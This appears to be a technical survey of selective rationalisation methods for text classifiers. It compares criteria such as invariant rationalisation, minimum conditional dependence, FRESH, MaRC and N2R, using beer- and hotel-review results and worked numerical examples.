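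| System | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Standard + A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| FR + A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

Liu and colleagues also tested the three beer aspects with rationales containing about 20% and 30% of the words. A2I raised F1 in all 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.6 points. Because each text result comes from a single random seed, the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one gain. On two sets of artificial graphs, tested with five seeds, the gains were 1.4 to 3.6 points, and the standard deviations across seeds were mostly about as large as the gains.

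The largest gain, on hotel service, is the least certain. Liu and colleagues copied the standard system's hotel scores, including 33.5 for service, from an earlier paper, but Chang and colleagues measured 39.1 for the same design and task. The gain on palate comes from selecting more words, 10.9% instead of 9.3%, since precision fell slightly. The nine-point gain on appearance is more convincing because precision rose from 69.3 to 78.3 while the selection stayed nearly the same length.

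With BERT, adding A2I to FR raised F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. All three scores are still far below those of the small recurrent networks in the table, so A2I doesn't solve the problems of pretrained selectors.

### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Adding an adversarial selector can also provide an interpretability guarantee. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2022) borrows a scheme from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover sends evidence to a verifier. The predictor is Arthur. One selector, Merlin, picks features to help Arthur predict the correct label, and another, Morgana, picks features to make it predict a wrong one. Arthur receives the features without information about which selector picked them, and it can abstain.

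Completeness is the probability that Arthur assigns the correct label to Merlin's features. Soundness is the probability that Morgana can't make him assign a wrong one. If Merlin and Arthur used full stops as a code for the label, they would have perfect completeness but zero soundness, because Morgana could send the same full stops from reviews with the other label.

If completeness and soundness are both high, the theory gives a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features. Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the selected feature has the same label as the text Merlin took it from, and doesn't involve human highlights. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) points out that precision is hard to measure directly, whereas completeness and soundness can be estimated from test data. An auditor could check the soundness of a commercial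 classifier by attacking it.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) sets out the bound's assumptions for two classes. In the ideal version, Arthur and Morgana both play optimally. Real networks don't, so the practical version depends on how well Morgana finds convincing features compared with Merlin. If Morgana is poorly trained, soundness looks high only because the attacks are weak. A2I's success rates have the same problem.

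The other assumption limits asymmetric feature correlation. Suppose 100 negative reviews each complain about the smell in a different phrase, and one of 100 positive reviews quotes all these complaints to reject them. Merlin can pick the right phrase from every negative review, so completeness is perfect. Morgana can cause a wrong label only in that one positive review, so soundness is 99%. Yet each phrase occurs in one negative and one positive review, so its precision is only 50%. The guarantee requires such concentrations to be limited, and a builder can't confirm that from completeness and soundness alone.

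## When the selected words are only correlated with the label

A selector can also pick genuine opinions about the wrong aspect of a product. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* gives the example of a beer review whose writer smells only "a malty cherry whiff". A standard system correctly predicted the review's positive aroma label, but the rationale it selected was entirely about the palate.

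A beer that feels good in the mouth usually smells good too, so this correlation is already in the data, unlike the punctuation codes that a selector creates during training. The decorrelated beer subset removes much of the correlation, but making such a subset requires separate ratings for each aspect. Several methods therefore try to learn from the original reviews without selecting words about the wrong aspect.

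### Why praise for the look predicts the aroma label

Suppose the aroma label depends only on what the reviewer writes about the smell, and that opinions of look and smell agree in 90% of reviews (an invented figure).

| Words about the smell | Words about the look | Share of reviews | Chance of a positive aroma label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Praise | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Praise | Criticism | 0.05 | 0.9 |
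| Criticism | Praise | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Criticism | Criticism | 0.45 | 0.1 |

When a review praises the smell, the chance of a positive label is 0.9. When it praises the look, the chance is (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82. The lowest possible prediction loss is 0.33 nats with the words about the smell, 0.47 with the words about the look and 0.69 with words about neither. A selector that starts on uninformative words can therefore lower its loss by switching to words about either aspect, and it may settle on the words about the look.

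The smell is the better clue here only if the predictor interprets it reliably. If reviewers describe smells in unusual terms and the predictor misinterprets 15% of the extracts, it will be right 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the look. The mutual-information criterion then favours the look.

*Invariant Rationalization* constructs a case in which comments on the smell, comments on the palate and the overall verdict all predict the smell label equally well, at 90%. The verdict is correlated with the label because the reviewer's score for the smell influences the verdict, whereas the palate comments are correlated with it for a different reason. Some of the remedies assume that no such influence on the verdict exists.

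### Invariant rationalisation

The first remedy compares groups of reviews, called environments. Words about the smell should predict the aroma label equally well in every environment, while the value of words about the look may vary. *Invariant Rationalization* suggests grouping by brand, since some brands are better at appearance and others at palate. Training has three players:

1. One predictor learns the label from the rationale alone. Its loss is L₁.
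2. A second predictor learns the label from the rationale and the environment that the review comes from. Its loss is L₂.
3. The selector minimises L₁ + λ max(0, L₁ − L₂), under a limit on length.

If the second predictor does better, the selected words must relate to the label differently in different environments, and the selector is penalised. Only the first predictor is needed at test time.

Suppose opinions of look and smell agree in 90% of reviews in one environment and 70% in another of the same size. When a review praises the look, the probability of a positive aroma label is 0.82 in the first environment and 0.66 in the second. The first predictor has to use the average, 0.74, and its loss is 0.573. The second predictor is given the environment, and its loss is 0.556. For words about the smell, both predictors have a loss of 0.325, so there is no penalty.

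The penalty for the look is only 0.017 nats before weighting. With λ = 1, the selector's loss for the look is 0.59, well below the 0.69 for uninformative words. Removing that advantage would take a λ of about 7. The environments must also differ in how well the look predicts the label. If a builder splits the reviews at random, the look predicts the label equally well in both halves and the penalty disappears.

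The method assumes that the true evidence relates to the label in the same way in every environment. Grouping by brand would break this assumption if fans of a famous brewery gave higher scores for the same description of a smell. The second predictor would then be more accurate because it knew the brand, even when the selector picked the right words, and the selector would be penalised for picking them.

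In a test on IMDB film reviews, the researchers added a comma or a full stop at the start of sentences. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. The standard system selected the added marks in 78% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. The invariant system never selected them and was 87.1% accurate. An adversary that reads the complement would not help, because any mark left there would help the adversary predict the label, so training would push the selector to include every mark.

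For the beer reviews, the researchers predicted each review's rating for the target aspect from its ratings for the other aspects. They drew both training environments, of 5,000 reviews each, from the half of the reviews with the smallest prediction errors, where the correlation is strongest. The selector had to pick one unbroken passage of fixed length. The table shows F1 against human highlights for passages of 20 words, about 16% of an average review.

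| System | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With a complement adversary | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| Invariant | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

The standard system's precision on appearance was 13.5%, lower than the roughly 18.5% expected from choosing words at random, so its selector must have been systematically picking words about other aspects. This was hard to detect from accuracy, because the system's accuracy for appearance on the validation reviews was 77.7%, less than four points below the invariant system's. The invariant system had the highest F1 in eight of the nine combinations of aspect and length, and narrowly missed it in the ninth.

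Choosing environments is the main practical difficulty. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) points out that there is no principled guidance for it. Its public beer data had a score for only one aspect per comment, so the researchers had to predict the missing scores from the text before they could form environments. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* cites a theoretical result that it is nearly impossible to divide a dataset so that invariance removes every misleading feature.

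### Minimum conditional dependence

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* needs no environments. It starts from a causal graph in which a hidden factor, such as a reputable brand, makes a beer likely to both taste and smell good. The reviewer's comments on the smell then determine the aroma label. The table of invented probabilities uses look in place of taste. If a review praises the smell, the chance of a positive label is 0.9 regardless of its comments on the look. In the graph, the words about smell d-separate the label from the words about look, which means that they block every path between the two.

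The criterion therefore looks for a rationale Z that makes the label Y independent of the rest of the text:

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X), where X is the full text.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. The predictor learns the label from both the full text and the rationale.
2. With the predictor fixed, the selector minimises the KL divergence between the predictor's output on the full text and its output on the rationale, plus the usual penalties on length and continuity.

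The selector no longer learns directly from the correct label. Its target is the prediction from the full text.

According to a theorem in the paper, a rationale makes the rest of the text irrelevant if and only if it contains every direct cause of the label. The theorem assumes that the label has no causal effect on the text. The paper calls this assumption natural because most datasets are built by collecting texts and then labelling them. Beer reviews don't fit this description well, since the drinker who writes the review also gives the scores. *Invariant Rationalization* models the overall verdict in such reviews as an effect of the smell score.

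If the verdict is an effect of the score, it contains information that the words about smell lack. Suppose the verdict and the words about smell each agree with the label 90% of the time, independently of each other given the label. When both are positive, the chance of a positive label is 0.99, compared with 0.90 from the words about smell alone. The criterion would then require the selector to include the verdict too. It would still require the words about smell, because that half of the theorem doesn't depend on the assumption. Invariant rationalisation can in principle exclude such a verdict, but only with suitable environments.

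There is a further difficulty with the theory. When the probabilities are exact, the average divergence that the selector minimises is

average KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z)) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X).

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the full text, and no selection can change it. Minimising this divergence is therefore the same as minimising H(Y | Z), as the mutual-information criterion does. Both criteria rank any two selections in the same order, so the theorem can't explain why one should work better than the other.

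The difference must come from training with imperfect predictors. Because the predictor also learns from full reviews, it can recognise useful phrases that the selector hasn't picked yet. One of the paper's own tests, which starts from a skewed selector and uses decorrelated palate reviews, supports this explanation. When the signal began at about 75%, minimum conditional dependence reached an F1 of 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR. Correlations between aspects are weaker in these reviews, so most of that gain probably comes from escaping interlocking.

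### Scoring a selection by what its removal changes

In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues object that both mutual information and minimum conditional dependence still rank correlated words above uninformative ones. They propose scoring the complement instead. The selector maximises the remaining discrepancy,

KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | complement)),

which measures how much the prediction changes when the selected words are gone. The predictor learns the label from full texts and from complements, and the selector's loss includes the usual penalties on length and continuity.

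The table compares the three criteria on the invented reviews, in nats. Lower is better for the first two, and higher is better for the third, the discrepancy.

| Selected words | Prediction loss from the rationale | Divergence between full text and rationale | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Look | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Apart from rounding, the first two columns differ only by a constant of 0.33. In the last column, words about the look score no better than uninformative words, because removing them leaves the words about smell in place. A selector that starts by choosing uninformative words therefore does not improve its score by switching to words about the look.

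Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that penalties such as the one for invariance can steer the selector away from correlated words only with exactly the right weight. If the weight is too low, the selector still tends to pick correlated words. If it is too high, a selector that has picked correlated words can lower its loss by switching to uninformative ones, and the penalty may outweigh the signal that distinguishes uninformative words from real evidence.

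The new criterion assumes the same causal graph as minimum conditional dependence, in which the label does not influence the text. This assumption fails if the reviewer's score shapes the overall verdict. Removing the verdict then changes the prediction, so the verdict scores better than noise.

It also depends on the real evidence being hard to replace. In the example, removing the words about smell scores only 0.15 because the words about look remain as a substitute. If opinions of look and smell agreed in 99% of reviews instead of 90%, the score would fall to 0.02, leaving the selector almost nothing to learn from. Repeated praise for the smell causes the same problem, as it does for the comprehensiveness score.

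Liu, Deng and colleagues train their predictor on full texts and complements but never on rationales. To get labels that depend only on the selected words, a builder therefore has to train another predictor on the finished rationales, as Jain and colleagues do. Liu, Deng and colleagues report agreement with human highlights but not accuracy, so their results don't show how well such a predictor would work.

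### Results on the original beer reviews

The table shows F1 scores against human highlights, with the share of words selected in brackets. All the figures come from Liu, Deng and colleagues, who took those for invariant rationalisation from another paper. The two newer criteria and the standard system used five random seeds.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target of 10%** | | | |
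| Standard system | 60.0 (11.3%) | 43.5 (8.6%) | 52.4 (10.1%) |
| Invariant rationalisation | 36.2 (10.0%) | 40.1 (10.0%) | 39.5 (10.0%) |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 (9.5%) | 65.8 (9.9%) | 53.1 (9.4%) |
| Remaining discrepancy | 65.7 (10.0%) | 68.1 (10.1%) | 63.5 (10.1%) |
| **Target of 20%** | | | |
| Standard system | 73.5 (20.5%) | 67.7 (19.4%) | 47.0 (19.7%) |
| Invariant rationalisation | 62.8 (20.0%) | 37.5 (20.0%) | 33.5 (20.0%) |
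| Minimum conditional dependence | 82.3 (20.0%) | 72.8 (19.3%) | 50.5 (19.6%) |
| Remaining discrepancy | 84.1 (20.4%) | 73.6 (19.2%) | 54.1 (19.6%) |

The standard system beats invariant rationalisation in every column, although it does nothing about correlations. The figures come from different implementations, so they don't prove that invariance is harmful. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* gives the standard system an F1 of only 23.6 on appearance at 10%, also copied from another paper, compared with 60.0 here. Still, the standard system's lead means that much of invariant rationalisation's original advantage may have come from a weak baseline or from training only on the most correlated reviews. Settling the question would require comparing well-tuned versions of both systems on the same data.

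The standard system's result on aroma at 10% has a standard deviation of 21.7. Four runs with an F1 of about 54 and one run close to zero would produce roughly the reported average and spread. The share of words selected barely varied between seeds, so a failed run would have picked the wrong words rather than too few. Someone who trained the system once could get either outcome. With the two newer criteria, the standard deviation on aroma was below 2.

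The remaining discrepancy criterion improves most over minimum conditional dependence on palate at a target of 10%, where its F1 is ten points higher and the standard deviation is 1.9 for both. Elsewhere the gains are about one to four points. At a target of 30%, the two criteria are within one point of each other on all three aspects. On appearance at 10%, both are close to the highest F1 possible at that length.

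Zhao and colleagues compared PoRat, their 2025 method, with invariant rationalisation and minimum conditional dependence on these reviews, but not with the remaining discrepancy, the 2024 criterion. At a target of 10%, PoRat scores about the same as that criterion on aroma and palate and leads by two points on appearance, though with a longer selection. At 20%, it leads by two to three points on appearance and aroma and by 7.5 on palate. PLMR, which uses BERT, does even better on aroma at 20%. A better selector or training schedule can apparently help as much as a criterion designed to exclude correlated words.

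### Does the rationale hide what the model uses?

If a classifier relies on colour, a rationale that contains only words about smell misdescribes it, as in the earlier example of the word "gold". *Invariant Rationalization* concedes that a rationale made of correlated words may faithfully report the model's behaviour. If that is the rationale's purpose, excluding such words makes the explanation worse.

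Invariant rationalisation and minimum conditional dependence change the model as well as its explanation. Their predictors assign the label from the selected words alone, so if the selector drops the comments about colour, the predictor can't use them. In the IMDB test, when the added punctuation marks began to indicate the wrong label, the invariant system was about 15 points more accurate than the standard one, a difference that a change to the explanation alone could not have produced.

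Excluding correlated words does not necessarily reduce accuracy. With about 20% of the words selected, minimum conditional dependence was 85.5% accurate on appearance, 88.4% on aroma and 87.7% on palate, within one percentage point of FR on each.

The reply is weaker for the selector, which still reads the comments about colour. It could infer a label from them and then select words about smell that match the label, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran. A builder can check for this by replacing praise for a beer's look with criticism and leaving the rest of the review unchanged. If the predicted aroma label often changes, the look still influences the result, even if the rationale doesn't show it.

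These selectors are suitable for preparing the input to a new predictor, but not for auditing an existing classifier that reads the full text, because that classifier may rely on colour as much as before. Before building a replacement, a team should still look at the rationales of a standard system, because they may reveal which misleading clues the training data contain.

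## Training without a game, from a classifier that reads the full text

A predictor trained only on selected words can learn any pattern in the selector's choices, including a code that uses punctuation marks to signal the label. A classifier trained on whole texts avoids this because its input doesn't depend on a selector.

FRESH, a 2020 system by Jain and colleagues, uses a full-text classifier only to find words for a second classifier, which assigns the label. MaRC and its successor, the rationalised transformer predictor, keep the full-text classifier's label and look for the words that support it.

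### FRESH: one classifier to find the words, another to use them

FRESH has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the "support" model, on full texts.
2. Use it to compute an importance score for every word, for example from its attention weights or gradients.
3. Turn the scores into a mask, either with a fixed rule or with a separate network that learns to imitate such masks.
4. Train a new predictor on the selected words only, and use it for all final labels.

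*Enjoy the Salience* (2021) describes two fixed rules for the third step. One keeps the k highest-scoring words wherever they are, and the other keeps the unbroken passage of k words with the highest total score. Suppose the support model gives these invented scores to words in the review with the negative aroma label: 0.40 for "cardboard", 0.20 for "wet", 0.18 for "gold", 0.15 for "Smells", 0.05 for "acceptable" and 0.02 for "of". With k = 4, the first rule selects "gold", "Smells", "wet" and "cardboard", for a total of 0.93. The second selects "Smells of wet cardboard", for a total of 0.77. The passage is easier to read, but it leaves out "gold", which may have mattered to the support model.

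Each step is ordinary training or a simple calculation, so the method doesn't need to sample masks or estimate gradients. The selector and predictor can't interlock, because selection finishes before the predictor starts to learn. Jain and colleagues reported in 2020 that variants of this scheme were easier to train than the jointly trained systems of the time and predicted labels better. However, the predictor can still pick up signals from the mask, as Jacovi and Goldberg's test of masks without words suggested.

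The quality of the result depends on how the support model's scores are computed. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) compared several scoring methods over five random seeds. The best were DeepLift, which measures how each word changes the output relative to a neutral input, and a scaled form of attention. On Yelp reviews, an easy task, a predictor trained on the words that DeepLift selected had a label F1 of 97.1, compared with 96.9 for a classifier given the full text.

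*Enjoy the Salience* also uses the second classifier's accuracy to measure how faithful the scores are to the support model. This is doubtful, because high accuracy shows that the selected words are informative, not that the support model used them. If the support model relied on "gold", a scoring method that selected words like "cardboard" and "stale" regardless of the model would probably give the second classifier more useful words than a faithful method would.

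### MaRC: a separate mask for every text

MaRC, the method in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, selects rationales without training a selector. It keeps a trained classifier's parameters fixed and adjusts a mask for one text at a time until the selected words satisfy several conditions. It imposes these conditions through regularisation alone, as terms in a loss.

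Each mask value mᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and blends the vector of word i with the vector b of a filler token:

rationale: mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)b

complement: (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢb.

The filler is the token that pads short texts to a standard length. The classifier has learned to ignore it, because it occurs in training regardless of the label. For a class c, the method minimises

−log p(c | rationale) + log p(c | complement) + α₁ (mean of m)² − α₂ (mean of log σ).

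The terms favour a sufficient rationale, an uninformative complement, few selected words and a smooth mask. In the film-review experiments, α₁ was 1 and α₂ was 1.2. The table applies the first three terms to the beer review, using mask values of 0 or 1 and invented probabilities for the negative label.

| Words kept | p from rationale | p from complement | Rationale term | Complement term | Sparsity term | Total |
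|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smells of wet cardboard" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 0.07 | −1.08 |
| "cardboard" | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.34 |
| Whole review | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.69 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The full phrase has the lowest loss. A lone full stop would do about as badly as an empty selection, because the classifier is fixed and can't learn to treat the full stop as a code.

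The complement term has no lower limit. Reducing the label's probability given the complement from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, while the sparsity term can never exceed 1. The method can therefore lower its loss by selecting more words even after the complement has stopped supporting the label, until the remaining words look like strong evidence for the opposite label.

A mask trained with the log-probability may also drop evidence that two classes share. In a collection of sports articles, the word "goal" suggests both football and hockey, so it does little to raise the probability of football over hockey. To keep all the evidence for football, including evidence that also fits hockey, the paper suggests replacing the log-probability with the logarithm of the sigmoid of football's own score.

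### How the mask becomes smooth

The method doesn't adjust the mask values directly. It gives each word i two numbers, a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and lets every word influence its neighbours. The influence of word i on word j is

wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ),

which falls with distance along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The mask value of word j is the sigmoid of the sum of all the influences on it, including its own weight.

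Take the three words "of wet cardboard" as a complete text. In the film-review experiments, every weight starts at 1.2 and every width at 2. Between direct neighbours, the exponential is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, and between the two outer words it is exp(−4/2) = 0.135. The starting mask is then:

- "of": sigmoid(1.2 × (1 + 0.607 + 0.135)) = sigmoid(2.09) = 0.89
- "wet": sigmoid(1.2 × (0.607 + 1 + 0.607)) = sigmoid(2.66) = 0.93
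- "cardboard": the same as "of", 0.89.

The search thus begins with nearly all of the text in place and removes what it can. Suppose it later reaches weights of −1 for "of", −1 for "wet" and 3 for "cardboard". The mask now depends on the widths:

| Width of every word | "of" | "wet" | "cardboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

With the larger width, "cardboard" raises the value of "wet" above one half even though "wet" has a negative weight. With the smaller width, the words barely affect each other. The last term of the loss rewards large widths, so the method tends to select phrases.

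Selecting every word or none avoids the usual continuity penalty but doesn't reduce this term, which depends only on the widths. The mask can still have sharp edges where they help. In a text of 300 words, reducing one word's width from 2 to 0.2 adds only 1.2 × ln 10 / 300 = 0.009 to the loss.

An unrestricted search may also fail by finding a strange blend of vectors that happens to produce a confident label, because neural networks respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. The smooth mask limits what the search can try. The method also adds random noise to the word vectors and sets some mask values at random to 0 or 1 in every step, so that a mask has to work under slightly different conditions.

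### What the film reviews show about the terms

The MaRC experiments used a BERT classifier that was 96.5% accurate on film reviews. Some versions of MaRC leave out one part of the method. Occlusion, a comparison method, replaces five tokens at a time with filler and records how the classifier's output changes. The ranking score measures how well a method ranks the words that people highlighted above the others, and passage F1 counts a passage as a match if it overlaps enough with a human-highlighted one.

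| Method | Word F1 | Ranking | Passage F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Without noise | 0.454 | 0.450 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |
| Without the smoothness term | 0.447 | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Without the complement term | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| Without the sparsity term | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
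| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Word F1 is weak evidence here. Annotators highlighted 31.4% of the words in these test reviews, so selecting the entire review would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48, slightly above MaRC's. The ranking and passage scores are better evidence, and MaRC scores highest on both.

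Its lead in faithfulness is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper says only Shapley values did better on the two faithfulness scores. But occlusion has a better sufficiency score, and one version of integrated gradients, a method based on the slopes of the output, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.528.

The smoothness term almost doubles passage F1 and slightly lowers comprehensiveness, as expected if it adds words that help a reader but matter little to the classifier. The paper defends including such words because context determines meaning. A reader shown only "good" can't tell whether "not" came before it, so the neighbouring words are useful even when they contain no opinion.

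The main practical drawback is speed. Each mask takes hundreds of passes through the classifier, or two to three minutes per text with BERT.

### One network for the label and the masks

The rationalised transformer predictor, also by Brinner and Zarrieß, learns to produce these masks directly. A single transformer reads the full text and outputs a label and a mask for every class, building the masks from a weight and a width that it predicts for each word. It therefore processes a new text in one pass instead of hundreds.

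For a training text with the correct class c, the procedure is:

1. The network processes the full text and outputs label probabilities and masks. The loss for the label is ordinary cross-entropy.
2. The program uses the mask for class c to make a rationale and a complement, blending words with filler as in MaRC.
3. The same network processes both and outputs label probabilities for each.
4. The loss for the mask is −log p(c | rationale) + max(0, p(c | complement) − a), plus terms for sparsity and smoothness.
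5. The program updates the network's parameters only through their effect on the first pass, in step 1.

The last step keeps the classifier from adapting to its own rationales. The loss on a rationale depends on which words the mask kept and how the network classifies them. Ordinary back-propagation would change both, and the network could then learn to assign a negative label whenever the mask kept a full stop. Here the gradients flow back through the second pass to the mask values, but training treats the parameters as constants in that pass, so it can lower the loss only by producing better masks from the full text.

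The limit a also removes MaRC's incentive to keep adding words. If a is 0.2 (an invented value), the penalty is 0.10 when the class has a probability of 0.30 given the complement, and zero when it has a probability of 0.15. The smoothness term now pulls each width towards 3 instead of rewarding ever larger widths.

For a given text, the only training signal for the masks of incorrect classes is a weaker penalty on length. So if the network marks praise in a negative review, it must have learned to recognise praise from positive reviews. Separate masks matter most when a text has several labels. In the collection of scientific abstracts, for example, a single mask couldn't show which sentence supports which hypothesis.

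The goals for the mask come from the three-player game, in which a selector helps a predictor and hinders a complement predictor. Here, one network takes all three roles and never trains on complements. The test of the complement is therefore weaker in one respect, since a trained adversary would find evidence that the ordinary classifier overlooks. But the weaker test is the right one for explaining this classifier, because if "stale" remains in the complement and the classifier doesn't respond to it, then "stale" played little part in the label.

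Brinner and Zarrieß say that this procedure leaves classification unaffected, and in their tests the label accuracy stayed at the level of an ordinary classifier. But the same transformer produces both the label and the masks, so training the masks also changes layers that the label depends on. The network could come to classify in a way that is easier to explain with a short passage. That might be welcome, but it would not be the classifier that label training alone would have produced. To explain a classifier already in use, a builder would still need MaRC or another method that leaves the classifier unchanged.

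Learning from many texts also seems to produce better masks than searching for a mask separately for each text. When Brinner and Zarrieß trained another network to imitate MaRC's masks, its ranking of words agreed with human highlights better than MaRC's own ranking did, scoring 0.565 instead of 0.428 on film reviews. They attribute this to the odd words in MaRC's masks differing from text to text, so that a network trained on many masks mostly learns what the masks have in common. But learning the masks slows training, because every update needs the additional pass and the masks take more epochs to learn than the labels.

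### Selecting words by how strongly the network responds

*Breaking Free from MMI* keeps a separate selector and predictor, and trains the predictor only on selected words. It changes the selector's reward, so that in the basic version the selector no longer learns from the prediction loss.

The reason is that once part of a rationale has been selected, the rest adds less information about the label. The paper's example is a restaurant review with the phrases "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Either phrase is enough to determine the label, so a selector that has found one gains little from adding the other.

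Suppose the labels are balanced, and two phrases each agree with the label 90% of the time, independently of each other given the label. One phrase provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and both together provide 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21. The problem gets worse as the predictor becomes more confident in the correct label. When it gives that label a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is 0.5, but at a probability of 0.95 the slope is only 0.05, so the selector receives almost no signal to continue.

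This doesn't hold for all words. "Not" and "bad" are more informative together than their separate contributions would suggest, and the researchers concede that the relation can go either way. To see what happens in practice, they took human highlights from beer reviews, replaced some of the words with random ones from the same review, and gave the results to a trained predictor. Once more than 60% of the words came from the original highlights, the loss fell more slowly as that share increased, while the norm (length) of the predictor's internal vector rose faster.

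The norm measures how strongly a network responds to an input. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which usually responds to only some directions. For example, if a layer keeps the first of two coordinates and discards the second, its output has length 3 for the input (3, 0) but length 0 for (0, 3). Inputs that resemble what the network has learned tend to fall in the directions it responds to, and unfamiliar inputs tend to fall outside them.

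The method, N2R, alternates between two updates:

1. With the selector fixed, the predictor learns to assign the label from the selected words.
2. With the predictor fixed, the selector minimises −log(norm of the predictor's internal vector), along with the usual penalties on length and continuity.

A combined version adds the prediction loss to the selector's update. The prediction loss gives a strong signal early in training, when the selector has found few good words, and the norm gives one later.

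The table shows F1 against human highlights on beer and hotel reviews. The small recurrent networks in the first four rows selected about 15% of the words. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds.

| System | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 35.6 ± 0.8 |
| Standard + A2I | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 2.5 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 36.5 ± 0.7 |
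| N2R | 72.7 ± 2.1 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 39.8 ± 0.6 |
| N2R + prediction loss | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

N2R clearly improves on the other small systems for appearance and cleanliness. On aroma, its lead over A2I is smaller than the variation between A2I's runs. The paper reports a relative improvement of 5.1% over A2I on hotel service, but this uses the score of the combined version, 49.5. With N2R's own score, the improvement is 3.2%.

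Llama's F1 scores are hard to compare with the others because it had no limit on how much text it could select. It tended to select fewer words, with higher precision. On hotel service, its precision was 77.3%, compared with 42.8% for N2R.

With BERT and about 10% of the words selected, N2R scored 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma. The best earlier system in that comparison, the causal method CR, scored 39.0 and 49.1. PLMR scored higher than N2R in a study that reports the same figures for CR, but the two studies may have used different versions of the reviews.

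The norm doesn't obviously prevent interlocking. The paper argues that a predictor trained on noise responds weakly to everything, but the selector's loss uses the logarithm of the norm, so only ratios matter. If full stops produce a norm of 0.2 and phrases about smell produce 0.1, the loss favours full stops just as strongly as if the norms were 2 and 1. A predictor that had specialised in full stops could therefore still keep its selector choosing them. Starting N2R from such a predictor, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues did with A2R, would be a good test.

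### Two mask methods from 2026

Two recent methods change how a mask removes information. Neither method's main experiments include results on ordinary text, so their value for reviews is still uncertain.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained classifier and train a separate network to produce masks for it. Like MaRC, this method leaves the classifier unchanged, but it has the speed of a trained selector. They tested it on DNA sequences, which a transformer processes as tokens, much like words. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes. The network then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in twenty minutes, or about a hundredth of a second each.

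The masks were hardly short rationales, however, since the average value was 0.73 and two thirds of the values were above 0.5. With these masks, the classifier was 98.4% accurate at assigning sequences to four broad groups of organisms, almost as accurate as without them. When Berman and colleagues rounded each value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.4%. A reader who saw only which tokens the mask kept would therefore miss much of what supported the prediction.

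Unlike MaRC's, their loss rewards a complement that leaves the classifier undecided between all the classes. This could cause trouble with mixed reviews. If a negative film review praises the cast and condemns the script, removing the complaints about the script leaves only praise, and the classifier becomes confident of the positive label. The loss then encourages the mask to select the praise too, although it doesn't support the negative label. The method also requires the classifier to give the classes roughly equal probabilities on a blank input, which is unlikely if it was trained on the original beer reviews, because most of them are positive.

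*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) trains the selector and predictor together and blends each dropped value with one drawn at random from the same feature in the data. This makes the gaps much harder to detect than when dropped values are replaced with zeros. With zeros, the predictor can use the pattern of gaps as a code. In artificial datasets, one feature determined which of the others mattered, so it was important in every case. Hide&Seek identified this feature at a median rate of 100%, compared with only about 51% for INVASE, an earlier jointly trained method, because INVASE's pattern of zeros already conveyed the feature's information.

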